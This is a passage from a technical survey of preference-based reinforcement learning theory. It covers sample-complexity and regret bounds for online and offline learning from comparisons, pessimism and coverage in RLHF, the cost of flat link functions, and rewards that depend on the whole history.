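A learner could also work out the reward function first and plan afterwards. Wang and colleagues object that gathering suitable data would require exploring the environment anyway. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, accept this requirement, and their algorithm explores the environment before querying the judge.

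The judge labels single state-action pairs as good or bad. The analysis assumes a Markov environment, an additive reward in which each pair is worth 1 or 0, and a judge whose label is right with probability above 1/2 + Δ. It does not need the Bradley-Terry model. The learner first collects trajectories by seeking out unfamiliar state-action pairs. It then chooses a batch of pairs for the judge to label, each time adding the pair on which the functions in its class could still disagree most. Finally, it fits a function to the labels, rounds each estimated reward to 0 or 1, and plans with the rounded rewards.

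The number of labels is of order H·dim²/Δ², where dim is the larger of the eluder dimension and a similar measure based on the covering number. With ten steps, a dimension of 10 and a judge who is right 80% of the time, this is about 11,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Unusually, the number of labels needed does not depend on the permitted error ε. Every reward is exactly 0 or 1, so once an estimate is on the correct side of 1/2, rounding it gives the exact reward. Rounding would not remove the error if rewards could take any value. The number of exploration episodes does depend on ε, and its leading term in tabular environments is H⁴SA/ε². In a simulation by Kong and Yang, a learner that chose its questions this way needed about 70 labels to get within 0.02 of the best policy, while one that did not needed about 200.

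### Estimating preferences without a reward

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) assume neither rewards nor links. Their method, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), estimates the transition probabilities and a function T(τ₁, τ₂), the probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂. The environment must be Markov, but T can be any function in a known class for which T(τ₁, τ₂) + T(τ₂, τ₁) = 1. They also assume that a von Neumann winner exists, which Wang and colleagues point out is always true if policies may be random.

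Each round of PbOP has three steps.

1. Fit T and the transition probabilities to the data, and keep every function that fits almost as well as the best one.
2. Using the most favourable of these functions, keep each policy that could still win at least half its comparisons against every rival.
3. Of the remaining policies, play the two whose comparison is most uncertain.

Since both policies might still be best, the regret in a round is at most about as large as the uncertainty. The eluder dimension then limits how often the uncertainty can be large. After K rounds, the regret is of order

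√(d₁HK log N₁) + √(d₂K log N₂),

where d₁ and N₁ are the eluder dimension and covering number for the transitions, and d₂ and N₂ are those for the preferences. Regret here means lost probability of winning, not lost reward. If both classes are linear, with n₁ and n₂ features, the bound becomes n₁√(HK) + n₂√K. No algorithm can guarantee less than order n₁√K + n₂√K, so PbOP is within a factor of √H of the best possible rate, ignoring logarithms.

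The lower bound comes from a simpler problem in which each episode ends with a label, success or failure. A preference learner can solve this problem by using an artificial judge that compares one trajectory from each of two policies, prefers the successful one, and tosses a coin if the labels match. If the two trajectories succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the first wins with probability (1 + 0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.65. The link is linear because the probability of winning depends linearly on the difference between the success probabilities. An algorithm that works well with preferences would therefore also work well with labels, so the lower bound that Chen, Zhong and colleagues prove for labels also applies to preferences.

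### When only the total matters

For whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues require the *total* reward to have a small eluder dimension. If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of d features, the total is too, so this adds no further restriction. But sums of nonlinear functions can be far more complicated than the functions themselves.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces this requirement with one on the environment's coverability, C. This is the smallest number for which, at each step, a single distribution gives every state-action pair at least 1/C of the highest probability that any policy gives it. In the original workshop, step 3 is the hardest to cover. One policy makes the machine good there with certainty, another makes it worn with probability 0.75, and either action can follow each state, so C = 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3.5.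 C can be small even with 10²⁰ gauge readings. For example, it would equal the number of actions if the operator's actions had no effect on the readings.

Their preference theorem assumes a Markov environment, an additive reward and the Bradley-Terry model. The class of value functions must contain the optimal one, and a second class must contain the result of one step of backward induction on any function in the first. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that about CH³ log N/ε² comparisons are enough, where N is a covering number, ignoring other logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the judge.

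In each round, the algorithm chooses a value function and a reward function together, favouring pairs that fit the data and predict a large advantage over a fixed reference policy. For every h from 1 to H, it follows the resulting policy for h steps, switches to the reference policy, and has the judge compare the trajectory with one from the reference policy alone.

Choosing the two functions together is important because fitting the reward first and then planning optimistically can fail. Chen, Jia and colleagues show this for a learner that sees total rewards. A wrong reward estimate can keep the learner in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the estimate, so it can need infinitely many episodes.

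They also show that learning from only the total reward can take exponentially more episodes than learning from a reward after each step. Their examples have two steps and known transitions, and each reward is a fixed function of a weighted sum of d features. Existing algorithms need on the order of d²/ε² episodes when given each reward. When given only the total, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in d to get reliably within 0.1 of the best value. The problem is then as hard as a known bandit problem in which almost every option gives the same reward and only those near the best one give more.

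The theorem is about total rewards, but it extends to preferences with a linear link if the observed totals lie between 0 and 1. The artificial judge from the last subsection can treat each total as a probability of success, draw a label from it, and compare the labels. A fast preference learner could then use these comparisons to solve the hard problem quickly, which the theorem rules out. Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories can therefore be much harder than learning from step rewards, and the reassuring answer of Wang and colleagues applies only when the total reward has a simple structure.

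### Which of these algorithms can run?

A bound on how much data an algorithm needs does not limit its computing time. Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient, because its second step has to compare all policies, including those that use the whole history. Backward induction cannot help, because the uncertainty about a pair of trajectories cannot be split into separate steps. The general algorithm of Chen, Jia and colleagues also relies on an optimization problem that they describe as inefficient. Their simpler method for deterministic environments learns from total rewards, not preferences. The reduction of Wang and colleagues runs about as fast as the learner it uses, so it is practical for tabular environments.

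Adding random noise to the estimated reward of each step lets a learner explore without searching over policies. Backward induction still works because the noisy rewards are additive. DPS explores in much the same way by drawing its rewards at random. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) applies the noise method to linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) credits Wu and Sun with the first efficient algorithm for linear MDPs. The 2026 paper also calls earlier tabular algorithms intractable even with few states, which is too sweeping, since both DPS and PEPS plan one step at a time.

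Their own algorithm, PROSTO, extends the idea to kernel MDPs. A kernel measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and the associated class contains functions that vary smoothly between similar pairs. PROSTO estimates the reward from comparisons by logistic regression with a penalty on complicated functions. It then makes two noisy copies of this estimate by adding an independent random function to each, with more noise where past comparisons have been uninformative. Backward induction turns each noisy reward into a policy, and the judge compares one trajectory from each policy.

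The regret is sublinear for every kernel in a widely used family, but the average regret can fall very slowly. If the kernel's smoothness parameter is half the number of input dimensions, the regret grows like K^(11/12), so halving the average regret takes 4,096 times as many rounds.

| Source | Markov environment? | Additive reward? | Bradley-Terry? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | If the chosen learner needs it | If the chosen learner needs it | Any known link with a minimum slope | Efficient for tables |
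| Kong and Yang | Yes | Yes, 0 or 1 per step | No, good/bad labels | Planning is efficient; choosing questions depends on the class |
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues | Yes | No reward needed | No | Inefficient |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inefficient in general |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Polynomial in the number of rounds |

### The cost of a flat link

Inverting a logistic link gives less precise estimates of the reward difference when the win rate is near 0 or 1 than when it is near one half. If the win rate is known to be between 0.65 and 0.75, the reward difference is between 0.62 and 1.10. A win rate known to be between 0.985 and 0.995 is ten times as precise, but the difference could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3. The table shows roughly how many comparisons it takes to estimate a difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

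| True difference | Win rate | Slope of the link | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,500 |
| 0.847 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 58,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 8.5 million |

The general bounds are even worse, because they use the smallest slope over the range of possible differences. If differences in total reward can reach 10, the factor 1/α² in the bound of Wang and colleagues is about 485 million. Part of the factor's size comes from their proof, which treats a win rate near 1 as if it fluctuated as much as one near 1/2. The number of comparisons needed for a single difference grows like 1/slope rather than 1/slope².

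The same problem appears in the theorem of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, inside the eluder dimension. For a logistic link, their bound on that dimension contains the squared ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest, which multiplies the regret bound by about 5,500. With ten features, the regret bound then exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first three billion rounds.

Chen, Jia and colleagues describe preferences as statistically equivalent to total rewards, but their proof contains the factor 4exp(2β)/β², where β measures how consistently the judge picks the better trajectory. The factor is about 30 at β = 1 and 19 million at β = 10. The corresponding factor in Pavlovic and colleagues' bound is 22,000. With ten steps and the kernel described above, their bound exceeds the greatest possible regret until about 10⁷⁰ rounds, or about 10¹⁸ without that factor. The bound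 is best read as a proof that the learner eventually converges.

The learner would need fewer comparisons if it compared trajectories of similar quality. A fixed comparator from a random policy is a poor choice for long episodes, because as the learner improves, its trajectories become so much better than the comparator that the judge nearly always gives the same answer. If the learner had trajectories worth 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, it could estimate the difference between the first and last by comparing neighbours, which would take about 91,000 comparisons in total instead of 8.5 million. PbOP and PROSTO both tend to compare trajectories of similar quality, since they draw them from two promising policies, but their bounds don't account for the comparisons this saves.

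Wang and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a local measure of slope could replace the global minimum slope and might remove the exponential dependence on H. The 2026 result on saturation-insensitive dueling bandits confirms part of this conjecture for problems with one state. For kernel MDPs, Pavlovic and colleagues proved a regret bound in 2026, but the whole bound is still multiplied by the inverse of the minimum slope.

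## What can a fixed set of comparisons guarantee?

So far, the learner could get feedback on any trajectory it produced. Engineers usually train language models on comparisons collected in advance, which is called offline learning. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, people ranked a batch of answers to sample prompts, engineers fitted a reward function to the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the model to score highly on the fitted reward. If the fitted reward is high for a kind of answer unlike those in the data, an offline learner can't check whether people like it.

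Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this procedure in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, so an episode has a single step. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner must find the weights θ.

### Fitting the reward

Maximum likelihood chooses the reward that makes the observed preferences most probable. For a single pair of answers, this means applying the inverse link function to the observed share of wins.

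With many answers, let xᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison i. The model gives this result a probability of σ(θ·xᵢ), so the best weights are those that minimise the misfit

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(θ·xᵢ).

L is convex (shaped like a bowl), so a computer can find its minimum easily.

The error bound depends on how steep the bowl is and how far chance has tilted it. Let Δ be the fitted weights minus the true ones. This error changes the predicted reward difference in comparison i by Δ·xᵢ. In the direction of Δ, the curvature of L is at least γ times the average of (Δ·xᵢ)², where γ is the smallest slope of the link over the possible differences. At the true weights, L would be flat if the data were unlimited. With n comparisons it has a random tilt of order √(d/n). The fitted weights have a misfit no higher than the true ones, so the rise from the curvature cannot exceed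 the drop from the tilt. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(average of (Δ·xᵢ)²) ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/n) / γ,

where C is a constant. The full version has a small extra term for directions that no comparison measures. With ten features, 10,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and reward differences of at most 2, the right side is about 0.34C. If differences can reach 10, it is about 800C and tells us nothing.

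InstructGPT's labellers ranked several answers at once, and its engineers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers became 36 comparisons. Although these pairs are not independent, Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate from them converges if rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking instead gives a smaller error with enough data, and their simulations with four and nine items show the same result.

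### A good fit and a bad choice

The left side of the bound is the typical error on the pairs in the dataset. An error that affects only rare pairs hardly changes it, but can still determine which answer looks best.

Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four answers. The judge compares A with B in all but one of the comparisons, and B with C in the remaining one. D, the best answer, never appears. The table shows a case with 10,000 comparisons in which B happens to beat C and the estimate of the second weight is exact. (A third feature, which is zero for every answer, is left out.)

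| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Lowest plausible lead over C | Lowest plausible lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.38 | 0.06 |
| B | 1, 0 | −1 | 1.36 | −1.48 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.38 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −1.32 |

A and B differ only in the second feature, so the 9,999 comparisons between them determine its weight accurately. The first weight depends on the single comparison between B and C. Since B won, maximum likelihood would increase this weight without limit, but the method bounds the norm of the weight vector, which keeps the weight at 1.36. A greedy learner, which takes the answer with the highest fitted reward, then chooses A, whose true reward is 1.0 lower than D's.

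B beats C with probability 0.269 no matter how many times the judge compares A with B, so the greedy learner's expected loss never falls below about 0.27. The proof gives a simpler bound of 0.1. But the typical error on the dataset is only 0.024 and keeps shrinking, because the error of 2.36 in the first weight affects one comparison in 10,000.

### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing a policy pessimistically. The learner keeps every reward function that fits the data reasonably well, calculates each policy's smallest lead in expected reward over a reference under any of those functions, and chooses the policy for which this smallest lead is greatest. It needs a reference because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

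With C as the reference, the pessimistic learner chooses D. One win doesn't rule out a low first weight, so A and B might be much worse than C. But D's lead over C is the second weight, which is between 0.06 and 0.14 according to the data. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic learner's loss fell towards zero and the greedy learner's did not.

Pessimism works because the learner only has to estimate the best policy well. Suppose the true reward is among the plausible ones. The chosen policy's true lead is then at least its lowest plausible lead, which is at least the best policy's lowest plausible lead, because the learner picks the policy for which this value is highest. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true lead and its lowest plausible lead. Errors about other policies don't affect this bound, whereas a greedy learner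 can fail if it overestimates any policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the pessimistic learner's requirement single-policy coverage and the greedy learner's all-policy coverage.

An online learner favours uncertain options, because trying them corrects its mistakes. Steier warns that offline, this optimism leads a learner to confidently choose poorly supported actions, since no new data will arrive to correct it.

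### Coverage depends on the reference

Coverage means that the data determine how much better the target policy is than the reference. The coverage coefficient measures how far they fall short:

coefficient = largest possible value of (error in the target's lead over the reference) / (typical error on the dataset's pairs),

where the largest value is over all the wrong rewards in the class. The pessimistic learner's loss is at most about this coefficient times the error bound above. For rewards that are weighted sums, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the way this bound depends on d, n and the coefficient.

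In the example, D never appears in the data. D's lead over C still has a coefficient of about 1, but only because the features make that lead equal to A's lead over B. If the reward could be any list of four numbers, the data would contain no information about D.

With B as the reference (last column of the table), D's lead over B has a coefficient of about 100, because it depends on the poorly measured first weight. The pessimistic learner chooses A whichever of B and C won their comparison, so it always loses 1.0. That is worse than the greedy learner, which makes this mistake about 27% of the time. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference. In their own example, these are the features of B.

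The guarantee still holds with B as the reference, because A is better than B. But it only ensures that the learner does at least as well as the reference, and B is the worst answer available.

InstructGPT's training included a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for such penalties, because the penalties keep the model near answers the data cover. The penalty is only a rough substitute for pessimism, because it measures distance from the original model rather than uncertainty about the reward.

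### From single answers to trajectories

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends pessimism to trajectories in an MDP. A trajectory's total reward can be given by any function in a known class, and the link can be any known increasing function whose slope stays above a positive minimum. The paper's algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps.

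1. Find the reward function that makes the recorded comparisons most probable.
2. Keep every reward function that makes them almost as probable.
3. Return the policy with the highest guaranteed lead over a reference, where the guaranteed lead is the lowest that any of the kept functions gives.

The reference is a distribution of trajectories, usually the one that produced one side of the comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value falls short of the target's by at most

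(coefficient/γ) × √(c log(N/δ)/n),

where c is a constant and N measures the size of the class in much the same way as a covering number.

This bound also applies to nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks, if the true reward is in the class. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards includes an error that more data does not remove. They bound the error in the weights, whereas Zhan and colleagues bound the error in the predicted preferences.

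If the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities and takes the worst case over both sets. Because the environment is Markov, the learner can estimate these probabilities one step at a time, and the data for this need to cover only the state-action pairs that the target visits. Estimating them adds a term to the bound that grows with the horizon and the largest possible total reward.

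Step 3 is hard to compute in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that alternates between improving the policy and updating an adversarial reward function to rate that policy poorly while still fitting the comparisons. They don't test it. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the theory of this field as relatively limited and calls sufficient conservatism a primary challenge.

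### Why covering every step is not enough

When a learner sees a reward after every step, the data only need to cover each state-action pair that the target policy visits. Zhan and colleagues prove that this coverage is not enough when the judge compares whole trajectories, even if a trajectory's reward is the sum of its per-step rewards.

In a version of their example, an agent presses one of two buttons, left or right, and then chooses again. In every recorded run it pressed each button once, starting with left in half of the runs. One possible judge gives 1 point for each left press, and another gives 1 point for each right press. Both judges score every recorded run at 1, so in any comparison each run has a 50% chance of being preferred. But the first judge would score two left presses highest, and the second would score two right presses highest. Whatever the learner does, its expected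 loss is at least 1 under one of the judges. If it had seen the reward for each press, a single run would have been enough to find the best choice.

In this dataset, each button appears half the time at each step. The target presses its button every time, so the highest ratio of the target's frequency to the data's is 2 for single steps. For whole trajectories the ratio is infinite, because no recorded trajectory presses the same button twice. Zhan and colleagues state that the trajectory ratio can be C^H when the step ratio is C, but the example in their proof also makes the trajectory ratio infinite.

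Even when the data include every trajectory, the two ratios can differ greatly. Suppose the data come from a workshop operator who chose every action by coin toss. Each trajectory that the policy "run when good, service when worn" can produce is then eight times as frequent under that policy as in the data, while the highest single-step ratio is 4. With 100 steps instead of three, the highest single-step ratio would still be 4, but the trajectory ratio would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

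If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the trajectory ratio, and a lower bound by Zhan and colleagues shows this is unavoidable. In the workshop, which has four fixed rewards, the coverage coefficient is far smaller because every trajectory provides information about the same four numbers. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies objectives that are nonlinear functions of the trajectory and states that learning them from outcomes may be statistically intractable.

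### Comparing single actions

The data requirements are much lower if the judge compares two actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues assume that the judge knows the expected total reward from taking each action and acting optimally afterwards, and applies the link to the difference between the two totals. The learner estimates each action's advantage, which is its total minus the best action's total. The best action therefore has advantage 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. In the workshop, for instance, running a worn machine at step 2 has advantage 0 − 1 = −1.

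Advantages usually stay small as episodes get longer. In a 100-step workshop, total rewards can differ by up to 100, which makes 1/γ about 10⁴³ for a logistic link. Advantages in that workshop are never below −1, so the corresponding factor for them is only about 5. If the best action in each state also beats every other by some minimum margin, the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The data must cover the states that the best policy visits and every action in those states.

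The learner then takes the action with the highest estimated advantage, without pessimism. Zhu and colleagues explain that pessimism is difficult here because these comparisons give information about the value of acting optimally after each action, but a pessimistic learner also needs the value of following other policies.

The assumption about the judge is also demanding, because someone who can compare actions by their long-term value already knows a lot about the best policy. If servicing a machine cost 0.1, a judge who looked only at the immediate result would prefer running a worn machine to servicing it, even though servicing it would allow the operator to earn 1 at the next step.

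### Adding new comparisons

The algorithm in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace and Schölkopf, 2024) starts with recorded trajectories and no preferences. It learns a model of the environment, simulates trajectories with it and has the judge compare them. It uses optimistic estimates to choose the comparisons and pessimistic estimates for simulated behaviour that the recordings do not support. Because the learner never acts in the real environment, the number of comparisons it needs still depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy.

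*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed dataset as the starting point for online learning. Its algorithm, PSPL, turns the recorded comparisons into a probability distribution over rewards and transitions, then runs online rounds from that distribution, much as DPS does. After K rounds, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and transitions. Agnihotri and colleagues say theirs is the first Bayesian guarantee for the final policy in preference-based reinforcement learning.

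The bound improves with the quality of the offline data. Let δ₂ be the probability that a policy built from those data alone is more than ε below the best. The leading term of the bound is of order

√(δ₂S²AH³ log K / K).

With 20 states, four actions, ten steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, the bound after a million rounds is about 4 if δ₂ is close to 1. If the offline policy is within 1 of the best value with probability 99%, the bound is about 0.4. According to the bound, good offline data can therefore replace 99% of the online rounds.

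### If the data miss the best policy

| Method | What it guarantees if the data do not cover the best policy |
|---|---|
| Greedy choice on a fitted reward | Nothing |
| Pessimism (Zhu and colleagues) | Nearly the value of any policy that the data do cover |
| FREEHAND (Zhan and colleagues) | The same, for trajectories |
| Comparisons of actions (Zhan and colleagues) | Nothing |
| PSPL (Agnihotri and colleagues) | A near-best policy after enough online rounds |

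Both pessimistic methods also guarantee, with high probability, a policy at least as good as the reference. This modest guarantee requires no further coverage because the coverage coefficient is zero when the target is the reference. If the reference policy generated the data, the learner should therefore do no worse than the system it started with.

Methods that avoid a separate reward function still need coverage. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular example, trains a language model directly on the comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound that depends on coverage and applies to every purely offline method, including DPO. If a different language model wrote the answers in the dataset, the relevant coverage is that model's.

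### If the preference model is wrong

All these offline theorems assume that the reward class contains the true reward and that the learner has access to the link function and the true states. Inferring the states would add another source of error.

Zhu and colleagues show that with unlimited data, maximum likelihood minimises the average divergence between the judge's actual preference probabilities and the predicted ones. If no reward in the class is correct, it therefore picks the one whose predictions are closest on average. Pairs that occur more often in the data have more weight in this average, so the people who collect the comparisons can affect the result without intending to.

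Suppose the judge prefers X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 90% of the time, and Y to Z 95% of the time. No latent reward fits all three numbers, because X usually beats Y, but Y beats Z more often than X does. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry fit gives X a reward 0.27 higher than Y's. If only one comparison in 50 is between X and Y and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the fit gives Y a reward 0.47 higher than X's. More data of the same kind would not correct this. It would also weaken the protection that pessimism provides, because the set of plausible rewards would shrink around the wrong one.

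Agnihotri and colleagues allow for one kind of error, a rater whose reward weights differ randomly from the true ones. They find that offline data is more useful when the rater is more competent. But if the same rater also answers the online questions and has a fixed, mistaken idea of the reward, more answers will reveal the rater's weights rather than the true ones. The loss then cannot be expected to fall to zero, as it does in the bound. The bound makes sense only if the online answers reflect the true reward, at least on average.

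## What if the reward depends on the whole history?

A judge may care about the order of events, or about whether something ever happened, and no sum of step rewards can capture that. Suppose the latent reward is a score for the whole trajectory, while the environment stays Markov and the agent still sees its state. With finitely many states, actions and steps, backward induction still yields a best policy if the entire history is treated as the state, but that policy may need memory.

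### A task that needs memory

The workshop's owner now wants to sell the machine. The operator should run it until it first wears out and then service it at every remaining step. An episode scores 1 if the operator follows this rule throughout and 0 otherwise. An operator who has followed the rule for two steps can face three situations at step 3.

| State at step 2 | State at step 3 | Probability | Correct action at step 3 |
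|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1/4 | Run |
| Good | Worn | 1/4 | Service |
| Worn, then serviced | Good | 1/2 | Service |

An operator who remembers step 2 always scores 1. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, and the machine is good at step 3 in both the first row and the last, so the policy must act the same way in both. Servicing the machine is then best, with an expected score of 3/4, and choosing at random gives less.

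Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) prove the same point in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* with a similar two-state example, where every Markov policy scores at least 1/4 below the best policy. A learner restricted to Markov policies therefore falls at least 2,500 short of the best policy's total over 10,000 rounds, however much data it collects.

The operator needs only one extra bit of memory, which records whether the machine has ever worn out. A learner that isn't told which parts of the history matter could store all of it, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. The methods below avoid this problem by limiting how the score can depend on the history.

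### Describing trajectories by features

Pacchiano and colleagues describe each trajectory τ by a list φ(τ) of d known features and score it as w·φ(τ), where the weights w are unknown. The features can be any functions of the trajectory. One might count runs of a good machine, and another might be 1 if the operator followed the owner's rule and 0 otherwise. The visit counts that Novoseller and colleagues use are a special case. The judge compares two trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry model.

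A policy's features φ(π) are the average features of its trajectories, and its value is w·φ(π). With the owner's rule as the only feature, φ(π) is 1 for the operator with memory and at most 0.75 for one without. The d numbers in φ(π) determine a policy's value, however complicated its use of the past. But the learner has to know the right features in advance, because comparisons could not reveal the owner's rule if it had been left out.

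When the transition probabilities are known, the learner can calculate φ(π) for every policy. Each round of the algorithm, LPbRL, then has four steps.

1. Estimate the weights from past comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights and a known limit W on their length.
2. Work out how far the true weights could plausibly be from the estimate ŵ. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid that is narrow in the directions that past comparisons have measured well.
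3. Keep every policy π that could still be best. Its estimated lead over each rival π′, plus an allowance for error, must be at least zero: (φ(π) − φ(π′))·ŵ + γ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ ≥ 0.
4. Of these policies, run the two for which ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖ is largest, and have the judge compare their trajectories.

The length ‖x‖ in steps 3 and 4 is √(xᵀM⁻¹x), where M is the sum of xxᵀ over the pairs of policies already played, much as in the regression for DPS. This length is large when x points in a direction that past comparisons have measured poorly. The factor γ sets the size of the allowance.

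The proof has to account for a mismatch between the accuracy of ŵ, which depends on the trajectories the judge saw, and regret, which depends on the policies' average features. Two policies with different averages can by chance produce trajectories with identical features, and comparing those trajectories gives no information. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, such comparisons increase the regret bound by only a constant factor and a term that grows logarithmically.

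With high probability, the best policy always survives step 3. The learner could therefore have compared it with either policy it played, and by step 4 that comparison would have been no more uncertain than the one it chose. This limits the regret in each round to a multiple of ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in the direction it measures, so the squares of these lengths add up to at most about 2d log T over T rounds, and the lengths add up to at most about √(2dT log T).

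The resulting regret bound is of order d√T, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on W, the maximum length B of the features, and κ, the inverse of the link's smallest slope. Regret here is the average shortfall of the two policies, which is half the dueling regret defined earlier. The abstract includes a factor S in the bound, apparently the number of states, but Theorem 1 has no such factor, and neither does the version of the theorem that Pacchiano and colleagues published in 2023. Known lower bounds for linear bandits also grow like d√T, so the rate is close to the best possible. But the constants are so large that, with ten features, B = W = 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for more than 100 million rounds.

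### How to cover the policies that use history

If the transition probabilities are unknown, LPbRL estimates them by counting and calculates each policy's features in the estimated environment. It gives each state-action pair tried N times an error allowance that shrinks like 1/√N. A policy's total allowance is the expected sum of these allowances along its trajectories. LPbRL keeps every policy that could be best given the allowances for the weights and the transitions, and again plays the pair of policies with the greatest uncertainty.

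These allowances have to be valid for every policy at once, because the learner chooses policies after seeing the data. The usual proof adds up the failure probabilities of all policies, so the allowances grow with the logarithm of the number of policies. With 20 states, four actions and ten steps, this logarithm is 277 for deterministic Markov policies and more than 10¹⁷ for policies that use the whole history.

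Pacchiano and colleagues use a covering argument instead. Only policies that are best for some list of weights matter. Every list the learner might consider is within ε of a point in a grid of at most ((1 + 4W)/ε)^d points, and the logarithm of this number grows only in proportion to d.

Errors in the transition probabilities need a second cover. After a given history and action, such an error affects the expected score only through a list of S numbers, the expected final score from each possible next state. Different policies and histories can produce infinitely many lists, but if scores are at most η in size, (4ηH/ε)^S lists are enough to approximate them all. The error term in the proof contains the logarithm of this number, S log(4ηH/ε), plus H log(SAH) to allow for different histories. In the example with 20 states, η = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, these two terms add up to about 417.

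One step in Pacchiano and colleagues' appendix counts only A^S policies, the number of deterministic policies that ignore both the history and the step number. This is too few for the theorem as stated. The cover by lists of values holds for all policies at once, so it should fill the gap with a similar effect on the bound.

Their bound for unknown transitions is of order

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT),

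up to logarithms. Pacchiano and colleagues call the first term the leading one, but all three grow like √T. With 20 states, four actions, ten steps, ten features and score differences of up to 2, the other two terms together are about 70 times as large as the first. Most of the guaranteed regret therefore comes from learning the environment. LPbRL also has to search all history-dependent policies in every round, and the paper gives no efficient way to do this.

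*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar model in which each episode receives its own rating. LPbRL uses two of the paper's lemmas about transition errors. The paper's algorithms cannot be used directly with comparisons, because each comparison requires two policies and the learner incurs regret on both.

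### A judge with internal states

Kausik and colleagues model how the history affects the judge, rather than using features to describe what in the history affects the score. Someone reading a long text may become amused, confused or annoyed, and this changes how they rate the next sentence. The learner can observe the text but not the reader's mood.

Their model has four parts.

- The environment has visible states and actions, and its transitions are Markov.
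- The judge has an internal state u, which can depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier internal states.
- At p chosen steps of the episode, there is a reward r(s, u, a) that depends on the visible state, the internal state and the action.
- At each of these steps, the judge gives a rating whose average is a link function of the reward. In the version with comparisons, the judge compares two trajectories, and the average answer is a link function of the difference in their rewards.

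With p = 1 at the last step, this includes the usual comparison of whole trajectories. In the workshop, the owner's internal state could be the bit that records whether the machine has worn out.

Kausik and colleagues prove that one can average over the internal states, given the visible history, without changing the value of any policy, so a policy's value can be computed without knowing those states. Their learning theorems make the stronger assumption that the visible history determines the internal state. If moods were random, a single trajectory would behave like the risky policy discussed earlier, which lost most of its comparisons despite its higher value. The learner must also know a class of functions that contains the true relationship between history and reward.

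### What the learner gains over storing the history

POR-UCRL, one of their algorithms for ratings, keeps every reward function and every set of transition probabilities that fits the data well. It then plays the policy with the highest value under any plausible combination. Its regret after T episodes is at most of order

(pS√(HA) + the sum of √(d_E·d_C) over the p feedback steps) × √T,

up to logarithms, where d_E is the eluder dimension of the reward class and d_C is the logarithm of its covering number. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions. With 20 states, four actions, ten steps and one rating per episode, its coefficient is about 126. A learner that treated the whole history as the state would have to replace the 20 in this calculation with more than 10¹⁷.

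The saving is possible because the next state does not depend on the judge's mood or on the earlier history, so the learner can still pool data from all visits to a state-action pair. The saving applies only to learning the transitions, and d_E can grow exponentially if the reward can depend on the history in complicated ways.

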